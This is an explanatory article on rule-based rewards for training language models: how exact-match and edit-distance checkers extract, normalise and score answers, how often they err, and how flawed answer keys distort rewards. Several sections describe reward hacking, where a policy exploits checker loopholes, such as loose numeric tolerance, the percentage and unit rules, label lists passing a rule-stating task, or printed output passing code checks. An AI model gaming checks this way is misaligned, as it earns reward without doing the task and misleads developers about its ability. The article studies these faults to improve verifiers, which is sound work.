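# Exact-match and edit-distance rewards for training language models: how they are scored, normalised and gamed

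## What is a rule-based verifiable reward, and why was it thought hard to game?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large body of text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

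A rule-based reward is a score computed by a program called the verifier. The verifier uses fixed rules, not a trained model, to compare the policy's output with a reference, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem or a human transcript of a recording. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on these scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

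### One training step

For example, a training question might be "What is 17 × 24?", with 408 in the answer key. The training software gives the policy the question and tells it to reason first, then put the final answer in a box. It collects several outputs, which differ because the policy samples its tokens at random. Each complete output is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group.

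Suppose the group has eight rollouts. Three multiply correctly and box 408. Four make mistakes and box 398, 308, 418 and 418. The last computes 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58, which are both wrong, but the two errors cancel and it also boxes 408.

The verifier now runs on all eight rollouts. It finds the box, extracts the contents, normalises them (for example, by stripping stray spaces or a final full stop) and compares the result with 408. Four rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The verifier doesn't check the working above the box, so the rollout with the cancelling mistakes gets the same reward as the three with sound working.

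In the last stage, the algorithm updates the policy. It first turns each reward into an advantage, which is the rollout's score relative to its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most familiar method, does this by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy. The reward doesn't identify the line where a failed rollout went wrong. The cycle then repeats with the next questions.

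*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts for each, over 10,400 steps. This required scoring more than five million outputs, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Human markers could not score that many, but a string comparison could, and so could the obvious alternative, a learned reward model.

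### Why developers chose rules over learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A second neural network learns to predict those preferences, and the policy then trains against that network's score. A learned reward model is useful because it can score things nobody knows how to write a rule for, such as whether advice is helpful, but it is laborious to build. DeepSeek-AI built two for the general, non-reasoning part of its work. The helpfulness model used 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model judged each pair four times, with the responses randomly assigned to first or second place. The safety model used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

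A learned reward model is only dependable on outputs that resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs away from that data, and any output that the reward model overrates earns a high advantage and becomes more common. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that this is why optimising against a static reward model eventually leads to over-optimisation or reward hacking. One can keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes, but this takes new labels and more computing power. Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, is meant to reduce both by training the reward model on the right-or-wrong verdicts of a rule-based verifier, so the ground truth still comes from a rule.

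*DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards, added with equal weight. The accuracy reward checked the boxed answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases. The format reward checked that the policy had put its reasoning between the designated tags. The company said it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a great deal of computing power and complicates the process.

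The full R1 model also had to write and converse, so its training brought back learned reward models for general requests. The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because the company found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets this order as deliberate, with rules alone while the reasoning skills are still fragile and preference rewards once those skills are solid. R1-Zero's results led others to imitate the approach. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that used neither a learned reward model nor human-written solutions to imitate.

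The name RLVR is slightly older than R1. It comes from Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's openly published recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Gupta and Joshi describe RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a program that either compares an extracted answer with a reference or runs code against tests. They attribute its appeal to its low cost, the fact that it needs no human annotation, and a widespread assumption that such a reward is hard to game.

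That assumption soon grew stronger. In February 2025, *PRIME*, by Cui and colleagues, described recent research as adopting "exact match with ground truth as unhackable rewards", citing Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 among its examples. "Unhackable" is a stronger claim than *DeepSeek-R1* made. That paper reported that rules gave a reliable signal in the reasoning domain and that rewards assigned by a model are more susceptible to exploitation as training goes on, which does not imply that rule-based rewards cannot be exploited. According to Gupta and Joshi, a later survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal similarly presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

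The argument has merit. A fixed program gives the same string the same score throughout training, and it doesn't rely on a learned judgement that could become unreliable as the policy's outputs change. Confident or flattering prose doesn't affect a string comparison. When the answer is a number such as 408, very few outputs will match it by luck.

But this argument depends on the rule being correct as well as fixed. A policy cannot trick a compiler about whether a program compiles, but a program can compile without doing what anybody wanted. A fixed mistake may even be easier to exploit, since the policy is rewarded every time it repeats the exploit. Researchers have since caught models gaming some fixed checkers, so the claim that fixed rules cannot be gamed at all has not held up. Gupta and Joshi still judge it sound to choose rules for their resistance to hacking, but they remark that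 what is new in RLVR is how often people treat the proxy as exact.

### Terms for the ways a reward goes wrong

Gupta and Joshi start by distinguishing the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier gives. These can differ in two ways. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards. For example, if the correct answer is 408, a verifier that accepts any box containing the characters "408" also rewards 1408. A false negative is a right output that the verifier rejects, such as "four hundred and eight" when it accepts only digits. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more realistic examples of false negatives, such as an answer of 0.5π in a geometry problem where the key has 90°, or "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours".

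Which outputs count as errors depends on what the designer wanted. The rollout whose two mistakes cancelled received a reward of 1, which is correct if the designer wanted the right product. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, that reward is a false positive, and the rule has a specification error, a gap between what the rule rewards and what the designer wanted.

Reward hacking means exploiting such a gap to gain reward instead of doing the intended task. With the careless verifier above, a policy could learn to box every whole number from 1 to 999 and pass any question whose answer lies in that range without doing the multiplication.

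The literature defines reward hacking in two ways. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adopts the behavioural definition of Amodei and colleagues, in which an agent exploits loopholes in an objective rather than satisfying the intended task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) follow Skalse and colleagues in taking the signature of reward hacking to be a rise in average reward while performance on the intended task declines. A policy that learns to exploit a loophole while its real skill holds steady is hacking under the behavioural definition but lacks this signature. A single lucky false positive is not enough under either definition. It becomes a habit only through training, and training has no built-in resistance to this because, as Moya and colleagues point out, RLVR maximises the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which counts correct responses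 and accepted errors equally.

A training reward can be checked against the oracle reward, which is the score a correct verifier would have given. If a careless verifier reports an average of 0.9 and a person marking the same answers by eye arrives at 0.4, the policy is receiving reward it should not. In practice, researchers approximate the oracle. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled training questions at each checkpoint, and they treated a growing gap between its marks and the training reward as evidence of exploitation.

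### Three faults that look alike

When a verifier rewards the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the checking program, in the reference answer or in the choice of what to check. The reward curve may look the same in each case, but each fault needs a different fix.

A checker has a bug when it does not do what its author intended. Searching for "408" anywhere in the box is a bug, and a programmer can fix it in a minute after noticing it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* calls such faults verifier implementation defects. One of its examples is a code checker that accepts printed output as evidence of correctness, and so can reward code that does not implement the required function.

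A verifier with correct code still gives wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. If the answer key has 418 instead of 408, the verifier makes both kinds of error, by rejecting the three correct rollouts and rewarding the two whose mistakes happened to give 418. Someone has to redo the calculation to find the wrong entry in the key, because reading the verifier's code won't reveal it.

The hardest fault to see is a checker that tests the wrong property, even though its code and answer key contain no mistakes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a task in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state the general rule behind them, for instance that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tests only whether the output assigns each example its right label, so a list of correct labels passes even though it states no rule. Debugging can't fix this, because the designer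 has to test for a different property.

The boundaries are not always sharp. Moya and colleagues describe code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. The fault could be an incomplete reference or the choice of "passes these tests" as the property to check. Gupta and Joshi treat the test suite as part of the reference when they define the reward, but as part of the checker when they list where errors enter. Their list has four places: the reference, the extraction of the answer, the checker, and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. A coding task in which the policy can edit files may offer such access, but a multiplication question does not.

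With any of these faults, what the rule rewards differs from what its designer wanted, so all of them are specification errors in the broad sense. Gupta and Joshi use the term only for criteria that are themselves mistaken, because a better verifier doesn't fix a bad criterion.

### All-or-nothing matching and graded distance

Rule-based rewards that compare an output with a reference fall into two families. One is exact match, which gives 1 if the normalised answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. It suits questions with one short answer, such as a number, the letter of a multiple-choice option or the verdict on a logic puzzle. In a multiplication problem, an answer that is off by one earns the same 0 as an irrelevant word, which is reasonable because both are wrong. Exact match looked secure because it gives no credit for near misses. But this also means that a policy that never solves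 a hard question gets no signal that it is getting closer, and whoever writes the rules has to foresee every legitimate way of writing the answer. Huang and colleagues observe that writing comprehensive rules takes time and expertise, and that even careful rules often miss edge cases.

A graded-distance reward scores an output by how close it comes to the reference. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If a speech recogniser writes "the cat sat on a mat" where the reference has "the cat sat on the mat", the two differ by one substitution in six words, so the output keeps most of its reward. Exact match would give it nothing, and would be nearly useless for a long transcript, since almost every attempt contains some slip. Graded rewards therefore suit speech recognition and document transcription.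 They also suit speech synthesis, where a recogniser transcribes the artificial voice and a program compares the transcript with the intended text. In software, a program can compare a proposed patch with the one the developers actually made. The reward for code in Cui and colleagues is also graded, although it counts the share of tests passed rather than edits. They used the word "unhackable" for exact match, and it does not easily extend to graded rewards, which give credit for partly right outputs and so leave a policy many more ways to raise its score without completing the task.

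## How does an exact-match checker decide that an answer is right, and how often is it wrong?

Like the verifier in the multiplication example, most exact-match checkers find the answer, normalise it and compare it with the reference, but they usually try several methods in turn. They can make mistakes at each step.

### Finding, cleaning and comparing the answer

ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a working example, simplified from the official evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. It first searches the output for \boxed{}, a command in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. It takes the last box if there are several, and counts opening and closing braces so that it captures a whole fraction. If there is no box, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes what follows. If that fails too, it takes the last number in the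 output. This last rule is a guess, and it would extract 3 from "so she has 42 apples, enough for 3 days" even if the answer is 42.

The program then cleans the string. It removes line breaks, spaces, final full stops, dollar signs, percent signs and degree symbols. It turns number words into digits and replaces LaTeX's several fraction commands with a single one. It also deletes units, using a list of more than a hundred words that comes mainly from MathQA, a set of word problems. The list includes ordinary nouns such as "monkey", "soldier" and "toy" as well as units of measurement such as "mph" and "hectare".

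The checker then compares the answer with the reference, first as text. If the strings differ but both are plain decimals, it compares them as numbers and accepts a small relative difference, 0.0001 by default. It compares intervals, matrices and equations piece by piece. It passes anything else to SymPy, an open-source algebra program, which tries to parse both expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero.

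The checker accepts different answers at different stages. If the key has 42 and the policy boxes "42." with a full stop, cleaning removes the stop and the texts match. If the key has \frac{1}{2} and the policy writes 1/2, cleaning rewrites the answer as a LaTeX fraction, and the texts again match. If the policy writes 0.5 instead, the texts differ, and the program can't compare them numerically because it reads only plain decimals as numbers and the key is a LaTeX fraction. The pair then goes to SymPy, and if the parse succeeds, 0.5 minus 1/2 is zero and the answer passes. An answer of 12/36 where the key has 1/3 follows the same path. A checker that only compared text would reject both 0.5 and 12/36. The designer might even want 12/36 rejected, since a teacher who had asked for lowest terms would mark it wrong.

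Any rule that makes a checker ignore differences in form can also make it accept wrong answers. The ModelScope program treats single letters such as m and t as units and deletes them when they stand alone, so m+1 and t+1 both become +1 and match. To handle percentages, it also accepts the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100. If the right answer is 408, 4.08 and 40,800 also pass.

The program also runs its extraction routine over the reference answer. If the reference is 1/2 without a box around it, the routine falls back on the last-number rule and extracts 2. The checker then rejects a policy that answers 1/2 and rewards one that answers 2. The reference is correct, but the error arises because the routine was written for boxed answers.

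Such details can change how models rank. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard whose old grader was built for answers introduced by one fixed sentence. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step. The grader extracted nothing from "\boxed{5} cars", parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and failed to match 0.333333 with 1/3. The company then re-scored all 3,751 submitted models with a new checker, Math-Verify, and scores rose by 4.66 points on average, or about 61 more problems out of 1,324. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they typically boxed their answers, which the old grader could not extract.

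### An audit that needs no human marker

Measuring a checker's error rate normally requires a person or a stronger model to judge which answers are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) does it without either, by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, that is a false negative. The method also detects false positives, which occur when a checker accepts a rewrite that does change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number.

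Xin applied 43 such transformations, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. Most came from three collections of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Big-Math. Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals account for only 0.1% of the answers in those collections, too few to test. Xin ran four checker configurations and recorded 307,420 verdicts.

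Two of the configurations used Math-Verify, one to extract LaTeX and the other to extract plain expressions such as 1/2. Another was DeepSeek-Math's string normaliser, which cleans the text and then compares it. The last, much like ModelScope's, was a three-stage cascade that compares text, then numbers within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then symbols. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The table gives the results for rewrites that preserve meaning.

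| Configuration | Accepted | Verdict returned | Largest sources of failure | Unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%), fractions against decimals (31.7%) | Rejects all; does not claim to handle them |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%), whitespace and punctuation (17.5%) | No verdict on any |
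| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%), sets (3.8%) | Accepts all |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%), maths-mode markup (22.8%) | Rejects all; does not claim to handle them |

Before this audit, the best-known figure came from Hugging Face's guidebook on evaluation, which reported that one checker accepted about 94% of its own reference answers and attributed the rejections to LaTeX parsing. Xin's results range from 53.8% to 95.2%, so the 94% figure describes one checker on one set of answers. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so a paper that names Math-Verify without specifying the setting omits a detail that can change its results.

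A configuration that claims to handle less is tested on fewer kinds of rewrite, so Xin's description of the range as covering identical inputs is not quite right. If every rewrite is counted against every configuration, Xin's tables imply that the DeepSeek-Math normaliser and the cascade each accept about 87%, and the plain-expression setting about 42%. The normaliser's apparent lead over the cascade therefore comes from its narrower claims. The same count widens the gap between the two Math-Verify settings.

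The failures are mostly trivial. Both Math-Verify settings reject \frac{1}{2} when a full stop or a line break follows it. Xin concludes that the problem is untidy strings rather than difficult mathematical grammar, which should make it easier to fix. But the 93.0% depends on what Xin chose to test. About half of the meaning-preserving pairs, 15,704 of 31,266, were whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets contributed few failures because there were few of them. They would account for a much larger share on a course about solving inequalities, where many answers are sets.

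The invented answers also affect the result. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the normaliser, at 87.8%, falls just below the cascade. The broad finding still holds, though the range is about ten points narrower.

There is also some doubt about which setting people use. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default. But according to Math-Verify's own documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the default tries LaTeX and plain expressions together, so neither setting in the audit is the default. The documentation recommends this combination for model outputs. It also cautions that the library extracts LaTeX only from inside markers such as dollar signs or a box, so the verdict can depend on how a programmer passes in the string.

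Some differences arise because the programs are built for different steps. When Xin left the answer inside \boxed{}, the LaTeX setting accepted 75.1% of cases, the plain-expression setting 8.0% and the normaliser none. The normaliser is designed to run after another program has extracted the answer from the box. On numbers in scientific notation, the LaTeX setting accepted every case and the other two accepted none. Xin doesn't count these differences as defects, since each program behaves as designed. They become errors when someone combines programs into a reward without checking what input each one needs.

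### When the checker returns no verdict

A checker can fail to accept a right answer in two ways. It can compare the answer with the reference and return "false", or it can crash, run out of time or fail to parse the expression, and return no verdict. Xin recorded these outcomes separately and defined the checker's coverage as the share of inputs that received any verdict.

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted all of those. It failed to parse the other 12.7%, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions, so the parser is what needs repair. An engineer who saw only the 12.7% failure rate might loosen the comparison rules instead, which would let in wrong answers without recovering any of the right ones. The Math-Verify settings always returned a verdict, but it was sometimes wrong.

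Counting crashes as rejections also distorts the count of false positives, this time in the checker's favour. Suppose a checker crashes on every set, and an auditor gives it a hundred wrong sets. If the auditor counts each crash as a rejection, the checker gets a false-positive rate of zero on sets, although it never returned a verdict on any of them. Xin therefore reports "not applicable" instead of an error rate of zero for any category with no verdicts.

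During training, the distinction between a wrong answer and one the checker can't parse usually disappears, because the algorithm needs a number for every rollout. In the ModelScope program, if SymPy can't parse an expression, the code keeps the raw string, none of the later tests succeeds, and the answer gets 0. The training log will show this as a wrong answer. Logging parsing failures in a separate column would take almost no extra work.

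Some researchers separate wrong answers from those the checker could not judge. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies signals inside a model that might predict its mistakes, reports excluding 1,682 of its 63,876 records because the output was cut off, the generation failed or the reference could not be parsed. Its error rates, between 6.1% and 49.4% in different test settings, therefore apply only to answers the program could judge. The paper also warns that its matching rule for the MATH problems misses some equivalent forms, so some of the "errors" may be right answers in an unusual form.

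### How 10,001 passes for 10,000

Xin's audit also found a false positive in the cascade's number-comparison step. The step uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001, which allows a difference of up to 0.0001 times the size of the numbers. The checker rejects 101 when the reference is 100, because the allowance is about 0.01, but it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the allowance is just over 1. If the reference is two million, an answer that is off by 200 passes.

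Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected all 1,287. The cascade's false-positive rate was 16.0%, which is the proportion of references in the sample that were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, and if the answers were in the millions, the cascade would give every such mistake full reward.

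The tolerance lets the checker accept 0.333333 for 1/3, an answer that shouldn't be penalised but that a strict numerical comparison would reject. The ModelScope program uses the same tolerance as Xin's cascade and so has the same weakness. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another checker, gives a default of one part in a billion, with a looser 0.001 for percentages. The default rules out 10,001 for 10,000, but by itself it would also reject 0.333333 for 1/3, which is off by one part in a million. No single tolerance suits both cases, but a checker could treat whole numbers separately, since they don't need one.

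### How often checkers are wrong about answers that models wrote

Xin's rewrites show which forms a checker mishandles. To measure how often a model uses those forms, someone has to collect real outputs and mark them independently.

Huang and colleagues did this for three rule-based checkers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. GPT-4o labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a general-science set, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

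They reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. They tested the checkers on the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model. All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on every mathematics set, but their recall was lower. The simplest checker, from the training library verl, relies mainly on string matching. Its recall ranged from 0.92 on MATH to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a harder set, and averaged 0.86, so it rejected about one right answer in seven. The Qwen and Hugging Face checkers, which can interpret LaTeX, did better, with recall between 0.86 and 0.95.

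Adding more string-cleaning rules would not fix every wrong rejection. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with n sides cross. The key gives C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The checker rejected the model's answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity written out, and no string-cleaning rule would convert one form into the other.

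Recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger. With the Hugging Face checker, it averaged 0.92 on answers from the two long-reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions, which only strong models solve and which tend to have complicated answers. If they are right, the same checker will reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve.

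Outside mathematics, the same checkers rejected a much larger share of correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions on physics, finance and other subjects, recall (the share of correct answers accepted) was 0.35 for the verl checker, 0.47 for Hugging Face's and 0.58 for Qwen's. Precision stayed at 0.98 or above, so nearly all the answers they accepted were correct.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of a checker's rejections were mistaken. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, and Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker from the PRIME project, rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two other language models re-marked these, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if both marked it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers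 read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, not the share of right answers that the checker rejected. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by referring to over 38% of model-generated responses. Big-Math has more than 250,000 problems, so four attempts at each makes about a million answers, and the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers are less than 9% of that. This estimate is rough because some outputs had no box. But if most of the accepted answers were right, it puts the checker's recall at around 0.9, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measured by a different method, even though the two studies' headline numbers look far apart.

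Because 38.5% of Prime Verifier's rejections in this collection were mistaken, only about three in five of the answers it scored 0 were actually wrong. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was natural language in the key or in the answer, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. For problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

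Some test sets are deliberately made up of hard cases, so their results do not estimate everyday error. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had chosen because their answers are hard to verify. One of verl's checkers accepted 10.1% of the right answers, the Math-Verify library accepted 38.6%, and verl's own version of Math-Verify accepted 68.4%. The three checkers accepted between 0.0% and 1.6% of the wrong answers. At its most lenient setting, a learned reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones on the same problems.

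*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a test set of 168 items, all of them cases where Math-Verify and a judge model disagreed. Such a set is useful for comparing possible replacements for Math-Verify, but Math-Verify's score on it does not measure how often the checker fails in general.

### When the answer key is wrong

All the measurements so far treat the reference as correct. Huang and colleagues, for instance, told GPT-4o to compare the answer with the reference and not to solve the problem.

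In widely used school-level math sets, plainly wrong answer keys seem to be rare, but bad questions are fairly common. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. One of the removed questions begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". Of 300 questions from SVAMP, another set of word problems, they removed 27 and corrected three. These counts are minimums, because they did not inspect questions where every model gave the answer in the key.

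*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more invalid questions in GSM8K that an earlier revision had missed. In many of them, the question describes something that grows or shrinks by a percentage each year, but the answer key uses the same amount of change every year.

A key can also be right but incomplete. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset of a model's answers to mathematics problems that had been marked wrong, which earlier researchers had built to study training on bad labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the answers and found that eight were right. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, re-checked the whole dataset against these lists, and removed 16.4% of the answers as correct. For 9.0% of the dataset, the problem had several valid answers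 and the key gave only one. Most of the other removed answers were equivalence failures of the kind already described. The true share could be slightly lower than 16.4%, because Zhu and Kang were willing to discard wrong answers that GPT-5 Pro had mistakenly listed as valid. Like the 38.5% in *TinyV*, the 16.4% is a share of the answers marked wrong, not of all answers.

Answer keys are much less reliable where the task is ambiguous. Zhu and Kang also took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that asks for a database query to answer a question in ordinary English. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and they corrected 372 of the examples (62%). Gupta and Joshi's survey lists other cases, including wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular programming test. It also lists errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human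 judgements on individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

Zhu and Kang argue that checker errors are often fixable engineering problems, while errors in the reference answers are the lasting bottleneck. The evidence only partly supports this. An error caused by a stray full stop is easy to fix, but their own dataset contained many right answers that a symbolic checker had missed, and Huang and colleagues' polygon example needs a checker that can do some mathematics. Checker errors and reference errors probably matter about equally for competition problems with numerical answers, but reference errors are clearly the bigger worry for database queries.

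### Which way the errors run

Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues found this on five datasets with three checkers, and Tao and colleagues found it on problems chosen for their difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Checkers make this kind of error more often because a right answer can be written in many forms, whereas harmless changes to formatting don't turn one number into another, such as 398 into 408.

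Designers sometimes make a checker reject some right answers on purpose to close a loophole. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the key is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the key is the interval. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, this is because a question may ask the model to solve an inequality, and a policy could otherwise learn to collect the reward by copying the inequality from the question. The documentation also recommends turning off some of the library's repairs for malformed LaTeX when it is used to compute a training reward, so that the policy has to produce valid LaTeX.

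When a checker accepts a wrong answer, the cause is usually a rule added to make it more lenient. The 0.0001 tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000, the percentage rule accepts 40,800 for 408, and the unit list accepts m+1 for t+1. Multiple-choice questions carry a different risk because the answer is a single letter. According to Math-Verify's documentation, its search for a choice from A to D will often pick up a separate letter elsewhere in the text, so a sentence that begins with the word "A" may count as choosing option A. Errors in the answer key also cause wrong answers to be accepted, because the checker rewards any answer that matches the key.

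Precision of 0.99 is also less reassuring for training than for a benchmark. Huang and colleagues measured it on answers from models that had not trained against the checker under test. That checker had not rewarded them for writing 40,800 in place of 408, so such an error may almost never appear in 8,000 answers. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, which may understate how often a policy in training will produce false positives it can exploit.

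## How is an edit distance turned into a reward?

For most graded rewards, the program computes the edit distance between the output and the reference, then converts that distance into a score.

### Counting the edits

A program can't try every possible series of edits, so it works up from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the output and the first j words of the reference. When one side is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In every other case, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

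- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats the output's latest word as an insertion;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats the reference's latest word as a deletion, meaning that the output lacks it;
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, which pairs the two latest words, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other.

This is the Levenshtein recursion. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a reward in a toy task where the policy has to produce a line from a film. A smaller example has the reference "the cat sat" and the output "a cat sat down".

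| | (nothing) | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| sat | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| down | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell depends only on the cells above it, to its left and diagonally up and to the left, so the program can fill the table row by row. The cell for "a" against "the" is 1, for one substitution. The next two words match, so the value stays at 1 along the diagonal. Inserting "down" raises it to 2 in the bottom right cell, which holds the edit distance.

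The same procedure works on characters. For a page of 3,000 characters, it fills a table of about nine million cells for each rollout, which still takes little compute compared with generating the page.

### Error rates above 100%

The word error rate (WER) is the number of edits divided by the length of the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

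The character error rate (CER) is the same fraction with characters in place of words. If a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the recogniser outputs "mad" for the last word, the WER is 1/6, or about 0.17. The CER is 1/22, or about 0.05, because one of the 22 characters (counting spaces) is wrong.

Despite the name, neither rate is a proportion, and both can exceed 1. Each deletion or substitution uses up one word of the reference, so together they can't outnumber its words, but there is no limit on insertions. An empty output has a WER of exactly 1, and a long output with many extra words can have a much higher WER.

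This happened when Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, tested an Amazon recogniser built on an eight-billion-parameter language model. Before reinforcement learning, its WER was 227.98% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone, a kind of audio it had not been trained on. For every 100 words spoken, it made about 195 insertions, 17 deletions and 15 substitutions. The researchers attributed the insertions to hallucination, in which the model writes fluent text that has little to do with the audio.

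### Eight ways to score one sentence

A reward should rise as errors fall, so the simplest conversion is to negate the edit distance. Shivakumar and colleagues use minus WER as one reward and minus the raw number of edits as another. WER divides the edits by the reference's length, which stops long recordings from dominating. Ten errors in a hundred words then lower the reward a tenth as much as ten errors in ten words. The raw count gives most weight to the outputs with the most errors. The difference matters less under GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group share one reference and the rescaling within the group cancels its length.

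Adding 1 to the negative WER gives 1 minus WER, so a perfect transcript scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) uses this form. *Thinking in Cocktail Party* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, to train a model to transcribe one chosen speaker from a recording of several. The model reasons before it answers, so the program scores only the text between the answer tags, then adds 1 if the tags are complete.

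The Fun-ASR report gives the range of its reward, 1 minus WER, as 0 to 1. WER can exceed 1, so this range is correct only if the code replaces negative scores with 0. Clipping keeps a single terrible rollout from producing a large negative score, but it also gives every rollout with a WER of 1 or more the same score.

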